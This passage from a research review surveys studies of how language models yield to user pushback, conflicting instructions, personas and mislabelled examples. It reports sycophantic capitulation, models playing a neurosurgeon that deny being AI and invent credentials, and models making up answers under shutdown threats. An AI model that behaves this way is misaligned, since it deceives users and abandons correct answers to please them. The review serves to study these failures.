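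A model that never changes its answer under pushback also keeps its wrong answers when users correct it. If it credits *The Moonstone* to Charles Dickens, for example, no user can change that. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer, right or wrong, when it had to answer the objection immediately. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, it abandoned 19.7 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 33.7 per cent of its wrong ones.

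With longer replies, the Qwen3 models also gained accuracy under pushback instead of losing it. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost 8.4 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the shorter limit and rose by 3.8 with the longer one.

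Aamir and Bin Adil capped replies at 150 tokens, so they may have underestimated how often larger models can correct themselves. But their trivia questions require less reasoning than Lee's multiple-choice questions. *Not One Belief* (2026), which tested conversational question answering, found that challenges without any content led models to change correct answers to wrong ones but did not lead them to correct wrong answers. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were no better at recovering from their own errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, but in most model families they were more likely to accept a correct suggestion.

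### An internal direction for capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked inside the models for a sign that they would abandon an answer. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, just before it replied to the pushback. For questions on which a model sometimes flipped and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average activations before holds from the average before flips. The difference is a direction, and activations further along it should make a flip more likely.

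They scored each direction by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen hold on questions left out of the calculation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they had decided in advance that a usable direction needed at least 0.70.

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached that score. In Qwen2.5, it was 0.63 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.62 at 3 billion, 0.78 at 7 billion and 0.72 at 14 billion. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore describe the direction as appearing at a threshold size rather than strengthening gradually. The behaviour showed no such jump, and the ratio of lost to corrected answers fell with each increase in size.

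Evidence for a sudden jump comes from only one family. Llama's scores rose more evenly, from 0.57 to 0.66 to 0.71, and its models are not independent tests because the developer made the two smaller ones by pruning the largest. In both families, a direction above the chosen cutoff appears somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Aamir and Bin Adil removed it from every layer while the model ran:

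| Model | Direction's score | Change in flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B prevented about a quarter of flips, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to capitulation in that model. Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that a direction's score predicts whether removing it will have an effect. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil did not run the removal test on the 14-billion-parameter model.

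The test also covered only questions the model had first answered correctly, so it did not measure whether the model became less likely to correct its mistakes. Lee's results make that a real possibility. Shifting Qwen3-4B's activations towards holding firm reduced how often it abandoned correct answers from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also reduced how often it corrected wrong ones from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

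### Effects that depended on wording

The most effective kind of pushback differed between model families. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to 49 questions under simple doubt but not under emotional pushback, and to 15 under emotional pushback but not under simple doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 19 and 45.

An earlier study by Aamir and Bin Adil, which used a single sentence for each kind of pushback, found that emotional pushback was much more effective than simple doubt against Llama 3.2 1B, with an odds ratio of 4. With five wordings instead of one, there was no clear difference, as the model changed its answer to 30 questions only under emotional pushback and to 35 only under simple doubt.

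Wording also affected how often models seemed to withdraw an answer without giving another. This happened in 0.9 per cent of responses to the original sentences, but in 25 to 30 per cent of responses to three of the four new sets. The new sentences often did not ask the model to reconsider. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends.

Running one model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the judge's label on about one response in ten. A difference of a few points between two model sizes could therefore come from the wording or the numerical precision rather than size.

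### Changes without pressure

Some answers would have changed even if the user had not objected, so Huang and Cai subtract the flip rate after a neutral remark. An early OLMo-3 7B checkpoint flipped 46 per cent of the time after such a remark, so this correction can be large.

Huang and Cai tested both possible first verdicts on every question, so a model that completely ignored its first verdict would flip 50 per cent of the time. The checkpoint flipped about 46 per cent of the time after a neutral follow-up, so its first verdict had little effect on its second. An opposing opinion from the user raised the flip rate by 24 points, to about 70 per cent. Without the neutral follow-up, a researcher would have attributed the whole 70 per cent to pressure.

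The control can also change a comparison between finished models. In one scenario, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the model has to say whether this was wrong. Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. An opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's flip probability from 12 to 94 per cent and the Instruct model's from 49 to 60 per cent. The two models differ by 34 points in their final rates and by 71 points in the effect of pressure.

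Aamir and Bin Adil do not subtract a neutral baseline from their flip rates, so some of the smallest models' flips may reflect general instability rather than pushback. Repeating their test with a neutral follow-up at each model size would show how many.

### Claims that are hard to check

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models from eight developers with reasoning switched off. They used 200 questions and had a user push a particular answer for three turns, in 13 styles ranging from plain repetition to logical fallacies and emotional appeals. The table shows how often the models had adopted the user's answer by the end.

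| Question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Common and clinical facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where it takes 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues propose that whether a language model yields to pushback depends on how much effort the claim takes to check, whether training discourages agreement, which model it is and how the user applies pressure. They combined the first two factors into one variable, question type, and fitted a statistical model to predict when language models would yield. Its fit was 0.523 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing question type lowered the fit by 0.485, removing the language model's identity lowered it by 0.139, and removing the user's tactic lowered it by 0.009.

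The large figure for question type partly reflects which questions were included. Questions about personal choices have a far higher rate than anything else in the table, and endorsing a user's choice is not clearly an error. Question type might matter less in a test with only factual questions.

The puzzles provide cleaner evidence because the easy and hard questions used the same puzzles and clues. All eight models gave in to the user more often on the hard questions. When ruling out the user's answer took 12 or 16 clues, they adopted it 48 per cent of the time.

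Most of these concessions came from models that did not have the correct answer. On hard puzzles, models yielded in 35.5 per cent of conversations about questions they could not solve and in 3.5 per cent of those about questions they solved reliably. With reasoning set to its maximum, the rate on these puzzles fell from 19.2 per cent to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5 per cent to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Claude ran out of tokens on some of the largest puzzles. Counting only the conversations it finished in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

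Larger models might therefore resist pushback better because they can solve more problems, although a comparison of models from eight developers cannot test this. Ability is only part of the explanation. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insisted that correct work on an engineering problem was wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna still confirmed the work 76.0 per cent of the time, although it solved only 64.5 per cent of the problems. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the work 98.5 per cent of the time and solved 95.0 per cent of the problems.

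### Collapse over 25 turns

Most of the concessions that Yang and colleagues recorded began at the user's first pushback, but that user followed a script. In Tang and colleagues' SPINE benchmark, a language model plays a mistaken user who answers each reply with a new argument. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the tested model endorsed a false premise or a stereotype within 5 turns and within 25 turns.

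| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 57% | 90% | 17% | 44% |

The false-premise columns include conversations in which the model never stated the correct position, which was common only for Olmo. Olmo was also given only the last ten turns, so the table does not show whether small models hold out longer than large ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested, but it also played the user and judged the replies, which could have biased its own result.

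With fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20 per cent of false-premise conversations, compared with 50 per cent in the full test, which used an adaptive user. A short scripted test can therefore make a model look much firmer than it would be with a persistent user.

Four of the models showed their reasoning. In the cases Tang and colleagues analysed where these models abandoned the correct position, the reasoning still contained it 50 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and scenario. They take this as a sign that models give in to please the user even when they can identify the correct position. That is plausible, but reasoning can also mention a position while rejecting it.

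Emotional appeals seem to matter more in SPINE than in Yang and colleagues' study. In SPINE, models weakened their position after 44.3 per cent of emotional messages, compared with 21.6 per cent of plain disagreements. Yang and colleagues found that emotional appeals worked slightly less well than plain repetition. Their comparison is the better test of tactics because they changed only the opening of each message. SPINE's simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

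### o3 and GPT-4.1

More capable models do not always capitulate less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* asked models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fabricated, then had the user claim the opposite of each verdict. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 abandoned a correct verdict in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.1, which does not use extended reasoning.

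The paper attributes this to a ceiling effect. GPT-4.1 had called 92.5 per cent of the reviews genuine before any pressure, so it had little room to move further towards that verdict. But across all six models in the study, this initial tendency correlated only weakly with capitulation (r = −0.16, p = 0.77). The explanation also fits the test poorly, because a user who disputes a "genuine" verdict pushes the model towards "fabricated", and GPT-4.1 had plenty of room to move that way.

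A simpler explanation is that o3 started with more correct verdicts that it could abandon. It initially judged 73.5 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 56.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. o3 abandoned about 24 per cent of its initially correct verdicts and GPT-4.1 about 23 per cent, so the gap almost disappears when measured this way.

Even these figures are uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. Because there are only two possible verdicts, o3's reported changes should have lowered its accuracy to 62.0 per cent, but the paper gives 66.5. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so the comparison is not direct evidence about the effect of parameter count.

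## Instructions, personas and examples that compete with trained behaviour

A prompt can also put pressure on a model before it answers, through an instruction that conflicts with earlier turns, a human identity for the model to adopt, examples with wrong labels, or an order never to admit ignorance. Model size poorly predicts how models handle conflicting instructions and assigned identities, and its effect on the other two varies between tests. The studies behind these findings measure robustness, often in models of different sizes. None measures how much responses vary when the same prompt is repeated, although one makes a claim about varied outputs within a conversation.

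### An instruction against fifty contrary turns

Suppose a customer tells the bookseller's assistant to reply only in Russian, but the conversation already contains several replies in French. The next reply could follow the instruction or continue the pattern. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, used conversations like this to test how long 13 models would keep following an instruction. The user's first message gave the instruction, and between 1 and 50 prewritten assistant turns then failed to follow it. The model answered one new question, and the researchers recorded whether the answer followed the instruction. They tested 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length and greedy decoding.

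Thirteen of the 16 instructions went to every model. Five of these required the same output every time, such as "USA" after a series of turns that were all "EU". The other eight required a new response to each question, such as a translation, a piece of code or a reply in a casual style. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over the 12 lengths.

| Model | Total parameters | Same output every time | New response each time |
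|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not published | 41% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 26% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 13% | 54% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32B | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Not published | 10% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 8% | 38% |
| Qwen3 | 30B | 4% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not published | 2% | 19% |
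| Hermes 4 | 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 | 235B | 1% | 32% |

The paper reports 10 per cent for GPT-5.2 in its main results and again in a later comparison, but its table on the effect of reasoning gives 17 per cent for what appears to be the same test.

Model size explains little of this spread. Hermes 4 has as many parameters as the two Llama models but almost never followed the instruction. The smaller Gemma model did better than the larger one when the output was fixed, but slightly worse when each response was new. Among the nine models with published sizes, the rank correlation between total parameters and instruction-following is about −0.08 for fixed outputs and 0.23 for new responses.

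Scores on two capability benchmarks, GPQA (difficult science questions) and IFBench (instruction-following), did not significantly predict the results either. The strongest correlation was between IFBench scores and results on the tasks with new responses (r = 0.55, p = 0.052). With only 13 models, a correlation has to be about that large to reach significance, so a moderate effect of capability remains possible.

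The averages also depend on which lengths were tested. Half of the lengths were eight turns or fewer, so a model that always followed the instruction for up to eight turns and never afterwards would average 50 per cent. When the output was fixed, four models had already fallen to 50 per cent or below after one contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 still followed the instruction 95 per cent of the time after 50 contrary turns.

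Post-training seems to matter more than size. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B followed 4 per cent of instructions, whether they called for a fixed output or a new response. Preference optimisation raised this to 11 per cent for fixed outputs and 22 per cent for new responses, and reinforcement learning added nothing. In Parikh's tests of an OLMo 3.1 model of the same size, answers to ordinary prompts became slightly less varied during preference optimisation. So although preference optimisation made OLMo more robust here, it probably did not make its responses more diverse.

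Models abandoned some instructions much more readily than others. With fixed outputs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 per cent of instructions that fitted its training, such as saying that the earth is round or that it loves being helpful, but only 6 per cent of those that required the opposite. When it dropped an instruction to say that it hated being helpful, the turns that contradicted the instruction moved it back towards its trained behaviour. Whether that is a failure of robustness depends on whether the model is meant to obey the user or keep to its training. Across all the models, the gap averaged 12 percentage points. It averaged only 4 when models had to express a like or dislike of helping within a longer reply, and Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the one to express liking.

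### Does varied output protect an instruction?

Eleven of the 13 models followed instructions more often when each response had to be new. Such tasks make the model engage with the question and also produce varied text, and either could explain the result. Camassa and Shiller tested the three remaining instructions on Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B to separate these explanations.

One instruction was to label each question "science" or "humanities", after turns that had labelled every question "economics". This requires the model to read the question but output only one word. The other two instructions were to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random topic, either animals after turns about geography or geography after turns about animals. With these, the model produces varied text without engaging with the question.

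| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always output "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% | 39% |
| Label the question | 20% | 17% | 93% | 43% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% | 57% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| The eight tasks with new responses | 38% | 57% | 70% | 55% |

On average, writing varied text improved robustness considerably, while engaging with the question made little difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that output diversity is the main predictor of robustness.

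The result for Llama contradicts this. The model followed the two one-word instructions 99 and 93 per cent of the time, but the two that required varied text only 51 and 73 per cent of the time. Camassa and Shiller call Llama a partial exception and say that its near-perfect scores left little room for differences, but 51 per cent is not near-perfect. Llama 3.1 also did much better with fixed outputs than with new responses. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of output. With fixed outputs, 98 points separated the best and worst models, while requiring new responses raised the average of all 13 by only 16 points.

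Even for the other models, variety itself may not protect the instruction, because a repeated word may simply be a stronger pattern to copy. After ten turns of "EU", a model can continue the pattern by repeating the last output exactly. After ten different passages about animals, it can't continue the pattern by copying and first has to infer what the passages have in common.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the same results. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 that a model will follow an instruction, and each contrary turn divides them by a fixed factor. If identical turns divide the odds by 3, the model becomes more likely to follow the pattern than the instruction after five turns. If varied turns divide them by only 1.2, this takes 26 turns. The starting odds are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the examples differs.

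Camassa and Shiller suggest that parts of the network that copy repeated tokens overwhelm the rest. But whenever their instruction required varied text, the turns contradicting it were varied too. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether asking for varied text strengthens the instruction or repetition in the contradicting turns strengthens the pattern. Testing an instruction to output one word against varied contradicting turns, and an instruction to write varied text against repetitive ones, would separate the two effects.

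Repeated answers can also mislead a model when no instruction is involved. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on prompts in which the worked examples all had the same answer and the final problem had a different answer. Throughout pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 tended to repeat the earlier answer. The 32-billion-parameter version solved the new problem more often, but not reliably. On a related test where the example answers ran 1, 2, 3, its accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. These results support the copying explanation, but copying does not explain why Llama 3.3 resisted repeated words better than varied text.

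The instruction's position may also contribute to the decline, since every added turn in Camassa and Shiller's conversations pushed it further back. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions in realistic text and found that models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. But distance alone cannot explain the advantage of varied text, since longer turns push the instruction back further. Filling the conversation with unrelated turns would show how much distance matters.

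In this study, "output diversity" is a property of the task, namely how much the required outputs differ from turn to turn. Greedy decoding gives no information about response diversity, so the study provides no evidence that models with more varied responses are more robust. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of 0 lowered instruction-following by an average of 5 points in the six models tested and barely changed their ranking.

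### Reasoning, warnings and self-prediction

Camassa and Shiller tested reasoning on two models, and it improved instruction-following in both. With fixed outputs, Hermes 4 rose from 2 to 68 per cent and GPT-5.2 from 10 or 17 per cent to 64. The paper's temperature comparison gives 53 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, so the exact gain is uncertain. With new responses, Hermes 4 rose from 4 to 60 per cent and GPT-5.2 from 57 to 92. With reasoning, Hermes 4 no longer did better when its outputs were varied.

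Reasoning did not always lead to the instructed answer. In one case, Hermes 4 reasoned that it should output "USA" but then output "EU". In another, it reasoned that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, because the earlier translations were in French instead of Russian. That is a reasonable guess, since a user who wanted Russian would normally have objected to the French.

Camassa and Shiller tried to remove this ambiguity by telling six models that someone had scripted the earlier turns and that they should still follow the instruction. On the "USA" test, instruction-following rose from 14 to 54 per cent in Gemma 3 12B and from 8 to 35 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, with smaller gains in three other models. Some apparent failures to follow instructions may therefore result from ambiguity about what the user wants. In the sixth model, Llama 3.3, instruction-following fell from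 100 to 52 per cent. Camassa and Shiller suspect noise, because they ran only 15 trials at each length, but a 48-point fall across all the lengths is unlikely to be noise.

Models were poor at predicting their own robustness, so asking a model how it will behave cannot replace testing it. When asked before the last question whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern, models were right 83.5 per cent of the time on fixed outputs. Always predicting the pattern would have been right 73 per cent of the time, because models followed the instruction in only 26.8 per cent of these trials. Llama 3.3 predicted in 14 per cent of trials that it would follow the instruction, but did so in 93 per cent. Asking for a prediction also changed behaviour, raising GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction by 23 percentage points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

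### Professional personas

A persona can conflict with what a model normally reports about itself. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, under six system prompts. Two prompts were neutral, and four described the model as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a restaurant owner or a classical musician. Each model had 50 conversations under each prompt and answered the same four questions about its knowledge in each one, for a total of 19,200 responses. The current version uses data that Diep repaired in September 2026 because some of the text sent to the judge had included the models' reasoning.

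Under the neutral prompts, models acknowledged being AI in 99.8 to 99.9 per cent of responses. Under the professional roles, they did so in 36.2 per cent on average, ranging from 60.1 per cent for the financial adviser to 24.0 per cent for the neurosurgeon. One model playing the neurosurgeon described its medical degree, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

The 36.2 per cent also depends on which questions Diep asked. The first was how the model had acquired its expertise, and across the four roles the model acknowledged being AI in only about 10 per cent of its answers. Disclosure rose when Diep went on to ask how the model could reason about its field, what the limits of its knowledge were and whether its account of its own thinking was accurate. Because the order was fixed, the increase could come from the questions or from the length of the conversation. The lowest rates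 are also imprecise, because the judge wrongly reported a disclosure in 7 (8 per cent) of the 87 responses where a person had found none. The neurosurgeon's rate on the opening question was only 3.8 per cent, which is lower than that error rate.

The published results allow several comparisons between related models:

| Models | Total parameters | Disclosure under professional roles |
|---|---|---|
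| Gemma 3 | 4B, 27B | 34.7%, 32.7% |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 70.4%, 64.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 109B, 400B | 15.0%, 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 | 8B, 70B | 2.8%, 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 671B, 671B | 74.2%, 17.6% |
| Qwen3 Instruct, Qwen3 Thinking | 235B, 235B | 73.0%, 24.4% |

In the first four rows, the larger and smaller models differ by at most 6 points, and the larger model disclosed more in two pairs and less in the other two. In the last two rows, models of equal size differ by 57 and 49 points. The reasoning model disclosed less in both pairs, perhaps because it followed its assigned role more closely. But the gpt-oss models also reason, and they disclosed more often than most models.

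Diep's statistical comparison supports the same conclusion. Adding parameter count to a statistical model that already included the persona and the question improved its fit by 0.012, on a scale where a perfect fit is 1. Adding the identity of each language model improved it by 0.380. Identity was bound to improve the fit more because it captures any effect of size and every other difference between the models, but the improvement from size was only about 3 per cent as large.

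A single sentence in the prompt had a much larger effect than model size. In a second experiment, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent, and describing the persona as roleplay lowered it to 12.4 per cent. The model is not asked directly whether it is an AI in any of the four questions, so it may be following the system prompt when it stays in character. The added sentence explicitly permits disclosure and gives it priority over the persona.

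The effect of permission varied widely between models. It raised disclosure by 87.5 percentage points in Mistral 7B, 69 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 in Llama 3.3 70B, and hardly changed it in either Gemma model. In Llama 4 Scout, disclosure fell by 8 points, from 13.5 to 5.5 per cent. That fall may mean little, because in the main experiment the same prompt and questions had produced no disclosure in 49 of the model's 50 conversations, a disclosure rate of at most 2 per cent.

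### Examples with the wrong labels

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested how misleading examples affect 21 models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models labelled text as safe or unsafe and, in a second task, labelled the sentiment of film reviews. Each prompt contained a few labelled examples, and the researchers reversed some of the labels. They measured a "safe radius", the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent.

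They had derived a theoretical prediction for a much simpler network, with one layer and linear attention. In that network, the worst-case error is at most

normal error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N

where ρ is the strength of the disturbance, d is the number of input features, m measures the network's capacity, N is the number of examples, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. A larger m shrinks the second term, and the tolerable disturbance grows with √m. Doubling the tolerance therefore takes four times the capacity.

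The results for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models on the safety task fit this only loosely:

| Parameters | Accuracy with correct labels | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 84% | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | 97% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3B | 100% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7B | 98% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Robustness increased up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. Zhang, Zhang and Liu measure m by the width of each attention head. This width doubles between the two smallest models, which should raise the safe radius by about 41 per cent, but the increases were 8 and 16 per cent. In Pythia, the radius was 0.31 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.22 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

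Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that capacity helps once a model can do the task, and that models below 70 per cent accuracy with correct labels have almost no robustness. The second conclusion largely follows from the definition of robustness, since a model that starts below 70 per cent will not normally rise above it when labels are reversed. The larger Pythia model started at 71 per cent, so it could lose almost no accuracy before falling below the threshold.

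A high safe radius is also not clear evidence that a model learned from the examples. When more than half of the labels are reversed, most examples support the opposite rule, so a model that still gives the original labels must be relying on what it already knows about words like "safe" and "unsafe". The published radii of up to 0.60 are hard to reconcile with the described method, which reverses at most half of the labels.

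Larger models can look less robust when every example label is reversed. In Wen and colleagues' tests on film reviews, small base models kept giving the original labels, while large ones often adopted the reversed ones. This need not conflict with the Qwen2.5 results, because a model that is better at inferring a rule from examples should ignore a few wrong labels but follow a complete reversal. The same ability could help explain an older finding, which Howe and colleagues cite, that attacks using long runs of examples often work better on larger models.

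Small models can also appear robust because they cannot do what an adversarial prompt asks. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models on texts that contained an instruction competing with the user's request. Qwen3-32B followed the embedded instruction nearly every time, whatever its form. Qwen3-1.7B kept to the user's request, mainly because it could not carry out the embedded instruction.

### Orders never to say "I don't know"

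*The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested how 11 models respond to orders not to admit ignorance or doubt. The 291 tasks measured whether a model could recognise an unanswerable question, ask for clarification or find an error in a draft solution. Kumar added a threat, such as shutting the model down, and an instruction that ruled out the cautious response.

Accuracy fell by 12 to 30 percentage points in eight of the models. The threat had almost no effect without the instruction, but the instruction lowered accuracy in the same eight models by 5.5 to 26.9 points even when the accompanying message was harmless. The smallest of these drops, in Gemma 3 27B, would not pass the stricter significance threshold that Kumar applied to the main test.

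When the prompt combined the threat with the instruction to answer every question, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly declined only 15.7 per cent of unanswerable questions, down from 100 per cent. Its accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. The drop came from following the instruction, which the scoring counted as an error, rather than from a loss of ability to answer questions.

Two Claude models barely changed overall, which Kumar attributes to Anthropic's training, but their accuracy on the clarification tasks fell by 14 and 20 points. Gemma 2 2B did not change significantly, while Gemma 3 27B lost 14.9 points. The two Gemma models belong to different generations, so the difference between them is weak evidence that larger models are more vulnerable.

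A follow-up experiment asked eight models about invented places, using five increasingly forceful prompts. On average, the models declined to make something up 88 per cent of the time with no pressure and 91 per cent when encouraged to try. The rate fell to 65 per cent when the prompt forbade "I don't know", then to 54 per cent under a stronger order and 52 per cent under a threat. The sharpest drop came with the ban, which suggests a threshold rather than a gradual decline. But the prompts are not evenly spaced in forcefulness, and the prompt that introduced the ban was also the first to demand a direct answer.

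The higher-tier model, GPT-4o, was more robust in this test. Under the stronger order, it still declined 96 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 67 to 34 per cent. GPT-4o mini was already less reliable before any pressure, and OpenAI has not published either model's size.
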